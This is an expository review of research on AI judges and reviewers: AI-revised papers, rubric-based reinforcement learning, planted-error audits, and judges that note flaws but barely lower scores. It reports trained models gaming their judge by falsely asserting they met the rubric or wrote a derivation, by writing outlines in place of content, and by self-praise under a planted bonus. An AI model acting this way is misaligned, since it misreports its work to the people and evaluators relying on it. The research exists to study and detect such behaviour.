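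Some human papers never reached the acceptance threshold. Most of those still scoring low after the sixth round were studies of what can go wrong with AI models, such as analyses of their failures, audits for bias and tests of ways around their safety rules. GPT-5.5's average score for this group fell from 5.00 to 4.75 after five revisions, and DeepSeek's fell from 5.60 to 5.15. Gemini's rose from 5.70 to 6.10 after four revisions, then dropped to 5.75. Human reviewers had given these papers average scores between 4.5 and 6.5, and ICLR had accepted several of them.

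The flat averages seem to contradict the idea that rewriting by a model always raises the score, but they are partly a result of selection, because Li and colleagues noticed this group for scores that had stayed low. They got better evidence by pairing each paper about limitations with a paper that proposed a new method and had the same score from human reviewers. The AI reviewers scored the papers about limitations lower, by 0.475 points for GPT-5.5 and Gemini and by 0.313 for DeepSeek.

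The result counts against the simple theory that AI reviewers reward any discussion of weaknesses, although exposing the flaws of other systems is different from admitting one's own. Li and colleagues speculate that the training that makes language models agreeable also makes them favour positive messages. If so, a plain admission of a problem might lower a paper's score, while a cheerful claim to have dealt with the problem might raise it.

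All of the AI papers, by contrast, were eventually accepted, although nobody had run their experiments. When reviewers wanted more evidence from a human paper, the revision could only improve the text. The system writing an AI paper could in principle have met the same request by predicting another result, and a reviewer that saw only the paper could not have told that the result was predicted.

### Revisions that add evidence

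In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave a revising system a paper, its code and a review, and let it change the code and run experiments as well as rewrite the text. They took 25 papers that ICLR had rejected and five borderline papers that it had accepted through five rounds each. An AI reviewer with no memory of earlier drafts scored every version and wrote the feedback for the next one.

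For comparison, the same system also revised papers without feedback, starting each round with the same instruction to criticise its own work and improve it. Scores rose much less in this condition. Both conditions involved AI rewriting and repeated scoring, so those two factors alone cannot explain the difference. The feedback must have raised scores further, but it could have done so by prompting better experiments or by showing the system which passages to rewrite for a higher score.

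In the main result, the average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best revision of each. Taking the best of five makes the gain look larger than it is. Even with no improvement, if a paper's five scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the highest would be 1.16 points above their average, which happens to equal the reported gain.

Vats and colleagues list every score for ten randomly chosen papers, and the scores vary considerably between revisions. One paper started at 5 and then received 3, 6, 4, 5 and 5. The average was 5.3 for the originals, 6.6 for the best revisions and 5.8 for the last revisions. Without selecting the best revision, the gain is therefore about half a point, which could still be luck with only ten papers. Stanford Reviewer, a separate AI system that gave no feedback during the revisions, also scored the originals and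 the best revisions. Its average rose from 5.50 to 6.15, a smaller gain that still supports the view that the papers improved.

The team also counted how many weaknesses the system resolved. The result depended heavily on the type:

- Of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines, weak evidence or unclear writing, it resolved 128 (85.3%).
- Of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself, such as a lack of novelty or significance, it resolved 2 (11.1%).

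Part of this gap comes from the system's instructions to leave a weakness unresolved if fixing it would mean replacing the paper's main contribution. Vats and colleagues also do not explain who decided that a weakness was resolved. If the test was whether the AI reviewer stopped mentioning it, the 85.3% figure has the same problem as the criticisms that disappeared in *LLM-REVal*.

An author can easily respond to a novelty objection in words, by describing the contribution more favourably or explaining how it differs from earlier work. Yet 17 objections to the papers' ideas survived into the final reviews. Fourteen of them named a total of 23 earlier papers, and the team confirmed that every one of those papers existed and supported the objection. This reviewer searched the literature afresh for each version, so it did not have to rely on the authors' claims of novelty. A judge that can check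 evidence outside the text may be less likely to drop an objection because of a change in wording.

### How often human reviewers change their scores

Human reviewers also raise scores after authors reply. At ICLR, authors can post a reply, called a rebuttal, and upload a revised paper. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compares reviewers' scores, saved when ICLR released the reviews, with their final scores.

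| | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with both scores | 26,878 | 46,353 |
| Rating unchanged | 81% | 75% |
| Rating raised | 17% | 23% |
| Rating lowered | 1% | 1% |
| Average rating, before and after | 4.86 → 5.14 | 4.78 → 5.15 |

Most reviewers kept their rating, and those who changed it nearly always raised it. The average increase was about 0.3 or 0.4 points, similar to the increases in *LLM-REVal*. Some of the increase was unrelated to the rebuttals. Many reviewers changed their scores within an hour of the release, when they could first read the paper's other reviews. In 2025, authors had posted no reply to about 4% of the reviews whose scores later rose.

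ICLR reviewers also score soundness separately, which can show whether they thought the work itself had become better supported. In 2025, they raised the overall rating in 10,728 reviews but changed the soundness score in only 1,325 of those, or about 12%. In 72% of the 10,728 reviews, they changed only the overall rating.

Reviewers may be giving credit for a good reply without believing that the evidence has improved, but there are more ordinary explanations. The soundness scale has only four steps, so a modest improvement may not be enough to raise the score. Reviewers may also update only the overall rating, because it decides whether a paper is accepted. The figures therefore can't establish that human reviewers make the same error, but they do show that a higher overall rating after a rebuttal is poor evidence of greater soundness.

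Kargaran and colleagues also used a language model to label the strategies in a sample of rebuttals, then used the labels to predict whether scores would change. Clarifications backed by evidence were associated with higher scores, and vague defences with unchanged scores. Promises of future work had a coefficient of 0.09 for a score increase (standard deviation 0.08 across repeated runs), so they had little or no clear benefit.

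Replies that agreed or disagreed without giving reasons were also associated with higher scores. This may partly reflect credit for admitting a weakness, but the category includes flat denials as well as concessions. Authors may also answer briefly when a criticism is minor and the reviewer is already nearly satisfied. The paper's first rating and the other reviewers' ratings were the best predictors. Kargaran and colleagues warn that none of these links is necessarily causal.

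### Why a judge might give credit for words

One possible cause is that reviewers are told to reward candour. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, encourages authors to disclose limitations, as Ye and colleagues note. In recent years, its reviewer guidelines have said that authors should be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations, and its author checklist has said that reviewers will not penalise such honesty.

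The guideline is a sensible protection when the reviewer is human, because authors would otherwise learn to hide their papers' weaknesses. But it doesn't specify which score the reward should affect. If someone pastes it into the prompt of an AI judge that returns a single number, any reward has to go into that number.

The AI reviewer in *AppliedScientist* must also consider whether authors discuss their limitations honestly, under "framing and positioning", which is separate from the questions about method. In the one full review that Vats and colleagues print, the reviewer praises the paper as "unusually honest about limitations" when explaining its presentation score. Its explanation of the soundness score instead mentions the quality of the analysis and the small size of some tests.

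Another possible cause is that language models have learned what persuades people. Psychologists have compared one-sided messages, which give only the arguments in favour, with two-sided messages, which also mention an objection. Meta-analyses by Mike Allen (1991) and Daniel O'Keefe (1999) both found that two-sided messages are more persuasive than one-sided ones when they answer the objection. Messages that mention the objection without answering it have no such advantage and can be less persuasive, although O'Keefe found no clear loss in advertising.

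If AI judges have learned this pattern from human writing and human ratings, a plain admission should earn little credit or even lower the score, while a statement that the problem is solved should earn more. The small and mixed effects of caveats would fit that prediction. However, people may have been right to find the successful messages in the human experiments more convincing, because those messages usually gave reasons why the objection was wrong, which "We have addressed this" does not.

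## Statements that a task is done or a problem is fixed

The strongest evidence that judges give credit for statements like "We have addressed this" comes from models trained on a judge's scores. These models make a huge number of attempts and keep whatever wording the judge accepts. But in a randomized experiment with ordinary coding agents, the agents' reports on their work made no measurable difference on average.

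### How a judge's score teaches a model to make claims

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained small language models to answer science and health questions, each with its own rubric. For a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature, an answer earns 10 points for stating that pure water does not always have a pH of 7, 9 for mentioning that the splitting of water molecules into ions absorbs heat, and 4 for noting that a pH value should come with a temperature. A judge, Qwen3-32B, marked each criterion as met or unmet. The reward was the points earned divided by the points available. If these were the only three criteria, an answer that met the first two would get 19/23, or about 0.83.

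The model wrote eight answers to each question, and the judge scored each one. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The reward applies to the whole answer and doesn't identify which sentence raised the score. If an answer that ends with "This covers the full derivation" scores higher than the other seven, that sentence becomes more likely along with the rest of the answer. If the judge also accepts the sentence as evidence of a derivation, answers that contain it will keep scoring well even as the derivation gets shorter or disappears.

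Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this process in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by building the bias into the reward. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found explicit self-praise in the answer. On a set of instruction-following tasks, the model took 478 training steps to start exploiting this bonus, compared with 116 for a similar bonus that rewarded certain words.

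The delay may have happened because, early in training, the odds that a successful answer contained self-praise were only about half the odds for an unsuccessful one, so the ordinary part of the reward discouraged it. Once the model discovered the bonus, self-praise spread quickly. The trained model scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions and 36.1 on a health test, compared with 33.3 and 47.4 after the same training without the bonus. These results show what a model may do if its judge rewards self-praise, but they can't show that ordinary judges reward it, because the team added the bonus deliberately.

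### Answers that claimed to contain a derivation

*OPD Before RL* had no such bonus. It compared two ways to prepare a model for training on the judge's scores. In the first, the model imitated finished answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score. In the second, called on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next word.

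The model prepared by imitation learned to claim success. One question called for a Boltzmann distribution, a formula for how likely a physical system is to be in each of its possible states. The model described a derivation without providing one, then added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." It also claimed that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, although the team's evaluations limited such answers to roughly 1,500 words. The judge gave this answer full marks and gave 0.648 to the other model's answer, which included actual formulas.

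To measure how common this was, the team took 4,096 responses from the imitation-trained model after 600 steps of training on the judge's scores. A search for words and phrases that claimed correctness or mentioned the rubric flagged 3,082 of them, or 75.2%. The same search flagged 1.7% of responses from the model prepared by distillation. The same judge then regraded the flagged responses under new instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met.

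| Stage of grading | Average score of all 4,096 responses |
|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.8297 |
| After the judge regraded the flagged responses | 0.4224 |
| After a further check of the quotations | 0.4040 |

The last step removed credit if the quoted text was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one. This made little difference because about 96% of the fall had already come from the regrading. The judge could therefore spot most of the empty claims once its instructions warned about them. Responses that the search had not flagged kept their original scores, so the flagged ones must have lost an average of 0.57 each.

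Some of that loss may not come from removing credit for claims. The new instructions also required quotations, which could lower an honest answer's score if its support was spread over many lines. The distillation-trained model's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but this is weak evidence against such an effect because the team regraded only the few responses that the search had flagged. Regrading a random sample of unflagged responses would show how much harsher the new instructions were in general.

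The size of the effect may also vary a lot. In a separate evaluation, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer to 500 new science questions under similar instructions. The imitation-trained models scored 0.682 and 0.815, depending on their size, and the distillation-trained models scored 0.735 and 0.829. The gap between the two methods was far smaller than in the table, but the judge and the answers were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

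Wang and colleagues suspect that the habit began with the larger model. It was instructed not to mention the rubric but also to maximise the score, so some of its answers may have contained claims of success alongside real content. The smaller model would have copied both, and the judge's scores would then have reinforced the claims.

In another run, the team removed the instruction to maximise the score, but the model still found a shortcut, this time by writing outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote instructions such as "Provide a quantitative example" without providing one, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. After 896 steps, a search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Some of the flagged lists may have been legitimate advice rather than failures.

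Unlike the claiming version of the monitor report, these answers never name a weakness. But the judge makes a similar mistake by accepting a statement about the work in place of the work itself. The outlines are closer to a plan to fix a weakness.

The shortcut can eventually make the reward useless. For 41.2% of the questions at step 600, the judge gave all eight answers full marks, so the rubric score could not favour an answer with a derivation over one without.

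### Misapplied criteria and missing criteria

Training on a rubric can go wrong even if no answer contains self-praise. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the rubric may leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

To find misapplied criteria, three stronger models checked the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, every 25 training steps. A credit counted as incorrect only if all three rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of incorrect new credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions.

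The team sorted 53,447 incorrect credits by cause. In 36.0% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 34.6%, the judge treated something missing from the answer as if it were there. In the remaining 29.4%, the answer contained a related idea or the right general topic, but not what the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of causes was nearly the same.

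No category covers answers that include claims of their own success, though the second comes closest, so we can't tell how much of this error is claim credit. A judge that reads "We have addressed this" may assume that the authors ran a test, even if the report never describes one.

A criterion missing from the rubric is a separate problem that a better judge does not solve. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger models compare medical answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. The models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, training had improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

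The rubrics are a likely explanation. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. A model can satisfy many of the inclusion criteria by adding text, such as a standard disclaimer. But the evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and the team trained only one model in each configuration.

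If a rubric awards points for discussing limitations, an answer that admits a weakness deserves those points, and a stronger judge would give the same score. But in the Boltzmann example, the question required a derivation and the judge gave full marks without one, so a stronger judge would have helped.

Training teams have started to track undeserved credit. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family regrades responses every 20 steps. The "overclaim fraction" is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge rejects. One judge may be stricter than the other, so the warning sign is disagreement that grows during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) tracks a similar quantity, "Vacuous Credit", by having a stronger model audit the evidence in each response.

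### An audit of ten announced fixes

How much a judge should trust a claim of a fix depends partly on how often such claims are true. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked ten such claims on AITRAP, a platform where AI agents work on problems together. All ten came from an account that announces repairs to the platform's code. Lei and Lei describe the account as a coordinating agent but also disclose that the paper's human author operates it, so the claims may tell us little about how AI systems report their own work.

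From 179 announcements, Lei and Lei identified 18 distinct fixes. Ten of these concerned particular code files, and the rest were claims about the system's behaviour, which nobody could confirm by reading the code. Each of the ten went through three checks:

| Check | Fixes that passed |
|---|---|
| The named file had changed at or after the time of the announcement | 7 of 10 |
| The named file contained the protective code that the announcement described | 6 of 10 |
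| The announcement gave both a file and a type of protection, so that someone else could look for it | 8 of 10 |

The first check is a poor one because a file that was fixed before the announcement fails unless somebody edits it again later, and even an unrelated edit lets it pass. The third check measures only how clear the announcement is, and a clear announcement can be false, so the second check is the only one that tests for the fix itself.

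Four fixes failed that second check, but the audit did not show that any of them was missing. In two cases, the code was in a different file. In the third, it was in a file with the announced name, but in a folder outside the search. In the fourth, Lei and Lei later found the code in the folders they had searched, including in a file with the announced name, and could not reproduce their original verdict.

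The audit found six fixes in the announced locations and matching code elsewhere for most of the others. Nobody ran the code, so the audit did not establish how many of the fixes worked.

Ten cases would be too few for a general estimate even with a better method. For a random sample of ten with six successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 26% to 88%. Lei and Lei point out that they checked every code-level claim in this collection, so sampling error is not a problem for the collection itself. But the results don't show how often fix claims are true elsewhere. No AI judge scored the announcements, so the audit is a reason to check claims of a fix, but not evidence that judges give them undue credit.

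### A randomized test of agents' own reports

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested whether an agent's report on its work makes a judge more likely to accept a failure. The experiment used 100 issues, which are reports of problems in real software projects. Each of 21 coding agents had already written a patch, a set of code changes, for every issue, and the project's tests had shown whether each patch worked. The judges received the project's name, the issue and the patch. They could not run the tests and had to decide whether the patch resolved the issue.

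There were 2,100 combinations of agent and issue. Each judge saw each combination in three versions, in random order:

- The patch alone.
- The patch and the agent's own final message about it.
- The patch and a final message that the same agent had written about a different issue.

The unrelated message is a placebo. Like the agent's message about the patch, it makes the prompt longer and exposes the judge to the agent's style, which might sound competent or confident, but it contains no information about the patch. If both messages made the judge accept more failed patches, the likely cause would be the presence of a message. If only the message about the patch did so, the cause would be what the agent wrote about the patch.

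Neither happened. The table shows the percentage-point changes in the share of failed patches that each judge accepted, based on about 820 failed patches per judge.

| Judge | Own message compared with patch alone (95% interval) | Own message compared with placebo | Placebo compared with patch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.47 (−4.16 to +0.99) | −1.22 | −0.24 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.49 (−2.84 to +1.67) | +0.24 | −0.73 |
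| GPT-6 Sol | +0.61 (−1.83 to +3.51) | +0.73 | −0.12 |

None of these differences is distinguishable from zero, and two of the three effects of the agent's own message are in the opposite direction to Li's prediction. The intervals are consistent with an increase of up to 1 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge, but not with a large average effect. The messages had no clear effect on judgments of working patches either. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, became unavailable partway through, and its partial results are also inconclusive.

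This is better evidence about cause and effect than any comparison of naturally different answers, because the patch stayed the same and the order of the versions was random. It still leaves several possibilities open.

Li used each agent's final message as written and did not vary the wording. A confident statement that everything works might persuade a judge, and a message that mentions doubts might have the opposite effect, so the two could cancel out. Effects could also differ between agents. For Gemini, the average effect ranged from −20 points for one agent to +11 for another, more variation than chance would usually produce (p = 0.032). But this was one of several exploratory comparisons, and each agent contributed few failed patches, so the variation may still be due to chance.

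A judge may also take the patch alone as a sign that the work is finished, since an agent normally submits a patch when it considers the job done. In a larger part of the study, with 35 agents and 250 issues, the judges saw only patches. For the median agent, Gemini and GPT-5 mini still accepted about 66% of the patches that failed the tests, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. A judge that already assumes success may learn little from a message claiming it, although there was plenty of room for a message to raise these rates.

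The experiment also counted only yes-or-no verdicts. A judge could become more confident in a bad patch without changing its verdict, and a soundness score out of ten might show that change. Some of the "failed" patches may also have been acceptable. Another model, given the maintainers' own fix for comparison, reviewed 175 failed patches that most of the judges had accepted and disagreed with the test result on 41.

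The larger part of the study suggests that code can mislead a judge without any accompanying claim. The judges had no messages to read. On the same issues, they accepted failed patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed patches from the less capable half. Li found the same pattern, again without messages, with eight configurations of a different coding agent, OpenHands. These are associations, and the agents differ in many ways besides capability.

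Several differences could explain why the science answers in *OPD Before RL* earned so much credit for their claims and the coding agents' messages did not. The science model had trained on scores from the same judge it misled. That judge also had to return only a list of met and unmet criteria, while Li's judges wrote two to five sentences of reasoning before each verdict. The judges were also different models. No experiment has separated these factors.

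### Does it matter whether success is visible?

A judge may be more likely to believe a claim when it can't tell from the work itself whether the task succeeded. Park and Choi (2026) partly tested this idea in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* They gave an AI agent two website-editing tasks. In each cycle, the agent proposed a change, and an evaluator decided whether to keep it.

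The first task was to increase sign-ups. A program that simulated users calculated the number of sign-ups from features such as page size and the number of steps, but the judge could not see this number. In the second task, the website had to meet five listed requirements, including an email field and exactly three steps, which anyone could check by reading the files.

The judge was a stronger model than the agent. It received the agent's summary, the complete files, the changes and its own past verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence and reject by default, and they included a warning that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups. The pilot had three runs of six cycles for each task and type of evaluator.

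| Judge's errors | Hidden number of sign-ups | Visible requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Changes without a real improvement that it accepted | 40% | 0% |
| Real improvements that it rejected | 37.5% | 0% |

The contrast is striking, but the numbers are small. Each task had 18 cycles, and the first column corresponds to 4 of the 10 changes that failed to help and 3 of the 8 that helped.

Apart from visibility, the tasks also differed in that the second gave the judge a checklist, while the first required it to predict how simulated users would behave. In one cycle, the judge accepted a new banner and a list of benefits because they seemed clean and helpful, but simulated sign-ups fell by 23. It also rejected the removal of an email verification step, on the grounds that this would only produce more unverified sign-ups. The removal counted as an improvement in the simulation, but many website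 owners would agree with the judge.

These look like bad predictions, or disagreements about the goal, rather than trust in the agent's claims. In all 54 cycles of the sign-up task, the agent said its change was an improvement, although 56% of the changes improved nothing. Because the agent always made this claim, the study has no verdicts without it for comparison and can't measure how much credit the judge gave for the claim itself.

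Park and Choi also tried a rule that accepted a change whenever the agent edited the files and gave a reason. On the sign-up task, it accepted every change. Sign-ups rose from about 33 to an average peak of 95, then fell to 77 as later changes undid part of the gain. On the second task, half of the changes it accepted achieved nothing. The rule failed on both tasks, which shows that this agent's claims were useless as a signal of progress. But the rule involves no judgment, so its failure doesn't show that an AI judge would believe the claims.

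Visibility also depends on what the judge receives. In an earlier version of the second task, the system cut off part of the judge's input and did not show the judge exactly what had changed. About 17% of the changes the judge accepted in that version brought no improvement. This error disappeared when the judge received the full text, the changes and its past verdicts.

The other studies only partly fit the explanation. A judge can tell that a science answer lacks a derivation just by looking for the formulas, yet Qwen3-32B gave full marks to an answer without one. It did much better when its instructions made it look for evidence, so making success easy to see is not enough if the judge doesn't check for it.

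In the coding experiment, whether a patch works is hard to see from the patch alone, and the judges made many errors, as the explanation predicts. The explanation also predicts that an agent's own report should carry the most weight here, but the report had no measurable effect. How easily judges can see whether the work succeeded seems to explain how often they are wrong better than it explains how much credit they give to claims.

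The lack of a new test in the monitor report is as visible as the missing derivation, so telling a judge to look for the test might help if it credits the statement "We have addressed this".

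## Judges that report a flaw and still give a high score

A judge may look for the missing test, find that nobody ran it, and still give the monitor report a high score. Several studies from 2026 describe judges that pointed out a flaw the author had not admitted, then hardly lowered the score. Dividing judging into four steps helps show where the flaw stops affecting the judgment.

| Step | In the monitor report | What can go wrong |
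|---|---|---|
| Detecting | The judge notices that all 40 transcripts were bug fixes | It misses this |
| Weighing | It decides how much this weakens the conclusion about the whole company | It treats a serious gap as a minor one |
| Recording | It lowers the score for "the evidence supports the conclusion" | It lowers the score for "clear writing" instead, or leaves the flaw out of its review |
| Combining | It turns the separate scores into a verdict, such as "approve" or "reject" | The verdict ignores the low score |

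A language model may not follow these steps in order, and may reach a score before it writes any criticism. The steps are only a way to sort the failures visible in a judge's output.

### How many flaws do judges detect?

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The errors included faulty equations, inconsistent numbers, false statements about cited papers and contradictions between the abstract and the body. The best of twelve reviewing systems found 81.1% of the errors in the machine learning papers, while two small models trained for reviewing found less than 3%. Almost all the systems found blatant errors more often than subtle ones.

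The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Instructions can also help. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models found only a small fraction of 145 planted errors, but adding one sentence that told them to verify the paper roughly doubled the number they found.

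A high score may therefore just mean that the judge missed the flaw. To study the later steps, researchers need cases in which the judge mentions the flaw in its own written assessment.

### Five wrong numbers in a paper

*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) made four altered versions of each of 60 papers on machine learning and related fields. The first had one wrong number in its text, and the second had five. Most of these numbers were off by 2 to 4 points, so an accuracy of 81.8% might become 84.8%. Each wrong number contradicted the rest of the paper, which still contained the true value or enough information to work it out. The third version left out the same five numbers, and the fourth left out the experiments section and all tables.

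Three Claude models of different sizes reviewed the papers, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. Each model estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions to a conference, where 50 meant a typical paper and 75 a likely acceptance.

| | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that quoted at least one of the five wrong numbers | 91 of 98 | 92 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
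| Fall in score with one wrong number | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Fall with five wrong numbers | 2.63 | 1.64 | 3.26 |
| Fall with the same five numbers deleted | 0.81 | −0.31 (a rise) | 1.12 |
| Fall with no experiments or tables | 0.08 | 2.47 | 6.27 |
| Average gap between two reviews of the same unaltered paper | 4.76 | 3.80 | 2.03 |

More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the five wrong numbers, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Only 6% to 14% of reviews of the unaltered papers contained one of these values by coincidence.

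The drops in score for five wrong numbers are small but probably not due to chance, since the 95% interval is above zero for all three models. But an author with a single review from Haiku or Sonnet could not detect such a drop, because two reviews of the same unaltered paper typically differ by more.

The count includes wrong numbers quoted in a review's summary, where the model may have repeated them as fact without detecting the error. But with every model, five wrong numbers lowered the score by about 2 points more than five missing ones, which suggests that the models detected some of the contradictions and deducted a little for them.

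A bigger complication is that evidence of any kind barely affected these scores. Haiku gave almost the same score to papers with no experiments. Before collecting any reviews, Nguyen and Bagci decided to draw a conclusion from their main comparison, between wrong and deleted numbers, only for models that took off at least 10 points when the evidence was gone. No model did, so the comparison was inconclusive by their rule. The models' scores may depend mostly on other things, such as the topic and the writing, and may not reflect any particular difficulty in turning a detected error into a lower score.

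Correcting errors didn't help the score either. In another experiment, an AI agent revised 24 drafts that contained up to six planted errors each. About three errors per draft remained when the agent had no automatic check, and none remained when a program recalculated the numbers after every edit. A fresh AI review of each final draft gave both groups the same average score, 27.0. The drafts also differed in other ways, and these were overall scores rather than soundness scores. Still, keeping only the revisions that raise the score would do little to make an agent correct its numbers.

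### Do some flaws deserve only a small deduction?

A small fall in the score is not always a mistake, and the 3-point fall in *PaperAnchor* could be about right. A human reviewer who finds five wrong numbers might ask for corrections without lowering the score, especially if the tables contain the right values and the main result still holds. The score in *PaperAnchor* also covered the whole paper, including its importance, and the instructions set no penalty for errors.

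In an early version of the study, models compared the unaltered paper with the version with five wrong numbers, and they preferred the unaltered one in 88% to 94% of pairs. This fits the defence well, because even a tiny deduction is enough to decide between two otherwise identical papers.

The defence is much less convincing for the papers whose experiments or tables had been removed. They still claimed results but no longer contained the evidence, and it is hard to see why that should lower the score by only 0.08 points.

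To settle the matter for the wrong numbers, researchers would need to establish the right deduction independently of the judge. Experienced human reviewers could score the altered and unaltered papers on the same scale, with no reviewer seeing both versions of a paper. The planted errors should also range from harmless to fatal. The defence would hold if the experts deducted about 3 points for five harmless errors and the judge deducted far more for an error that overturned the main result, but it would fail if the judge deducted about 3 points in both cases.

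School exams already have an independent standard, the marking scheme. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models mark 224 answers from high school mathematics exams. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, the two human marks were identical in 82% of cases and never differed by two points or more. Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by at least two points on 64 of the 224 answers. In 26 of those, the main disagreement was over how serious an error was.

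One student who had to simplify an expression wrote 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x near the start, so the rest of the answer was about the wrong function. Gemini labelled this a "Major Error" but gave the answer 11 marks out of 14, while the expert gave it 2. The justification in Gemini's output was that the later steps were valid given the earlier mistake. Teachers often give credit on that basis, but the expert did not do so here.

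On another answer, Gemini identified that the student had checked only the first few terms of a sequence and then added up the terms incorrectly. It gave 10 marks, compared with the expert's 5. These examples show that a judge can name an error and then deduct too little when the right deduction is known. Mao and colleagues selected them for their large scoring gaps, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

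### A critical finding with a middling score

An even clearer case comes from a judge whose rubric specified what score to give. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) proposed replacing research papers with packages of files that AI agents can use directly. Each package contains its claims, the experiments behind them, the code, the results and the approaches that failed. An AI auditor reads the package, lists what it finds, labels each finding from "suggestion" to "critical", and scores the package from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

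To test the auditor, the team planted five problems in each of 23 packages:

| Planted problem | Detected |
|---|---|
| A claim that cites an experiment that does not exist | 23 of 23 |
| A claim in favour of an approach that the package lists as a dead end | 23 of 23 |
| A narrow claim rewritten as a universal one | 23 of 23 |
| A main claim that no longer states what would disprove it | 21 of 23 |
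| An experiment that refers to a claim that does not exist | 5 of 23 |

In the last row, the auditor failed to detect the flaw. It worked through the claims one by one, so it rarely looked at an experiment that no claim cited.

The auditor labelled 22 of the 23 problems with dead ends as critical. The relevant score, "exploration integrity", partly measures whether the record of failed approaches agrees with the claims. Under the rubric, a record that contradicts the claims should get a 1, and one that is boilerplate should get a 2. The auditor gave a 3 or a 4 in all 22 cases.

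The auditor found the flaw, recorded it under the right quality and called it critical, but did not apply the penalty the rubric had already set. The high scores therefore can't be defended on the grounds that the flaw was minor.

### Defects filed under "brand voice"

A judge can also note a flaw and then omit it from its final review. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that keeps a log while it reads a paper. In a test on 115 papers with one planted error each, the final reviews listed the error as a weakness in only 27% of cases. The reviewer had missed many of the other errors, but it had logged some and then left them out of the review. The AAAI pilot lost some of its findings in a similar way.

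In other cases the finding survives but ends up under the wrong criterion. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A judge read test conversations and gave each one a pass or a fail on three criteria:

- "Intent", for handling what the customer wants.
- "Brand voice", for sounding like the brand.
- "Personalization", for adapting to the individual customer.

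The judge could also add a note about a suspected bug, and did so for 125 of 220 conversations. According to a keyword search, 114 of these notes described a problem with confirming an order or keeping track of the cart. The rubric had no criterion for either, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice".

In one conversation, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would check the cart for dairy first. This case also ended up under "brand voice", so a manager who looked only at the scores would see a problem with the agent's tone.

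The judge misfiled the 113 notes mainly because the rubric had no suitable place for them. They also shouldn't be counted as 113 confirmed defects, because some of the judge's notes were probably false alarms. The judge wrote a note for 57% of the conversations, but when two people independently read a sample of 80 test conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. The comparison is imperfect, since people miss defects and the samples may differ.

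### Verdicts that ignore the findings

The ordering agent also had a release gate, an automatic check that passed or failed each conversation. The gate passed all 220, but it never received the judge's 125 notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule in the test.

An earlier set of 381 conversations showed the same pattern. The gate failed 121 of them, each time because the agent had not responded. The judge wrote notes about 144 conversations in which the agent did respond, and the gate passed all 144. In a separate analysis of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects.

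The zero out of 220 therefore isn't evidence of how the judge weighs a flaw. A much harsher judge would have produced the same zero, because nobody had connected the judge's scores to the gate. Connecting them would be easy, but with the current rubric, the gate would then block the agent for its "brand voice".

The auditor of research packages bases its overall grade on the average of six scores and a minimum for each one. In 17 of the 23 packages, it made the more surprising mistake of rounding the average up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. For example, hypothetical scores of 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3 average 3.67, which misses a threshold of 3.7 unless it is rounded up. All 23 packages contained planted problems, and the auditor had found most of them.

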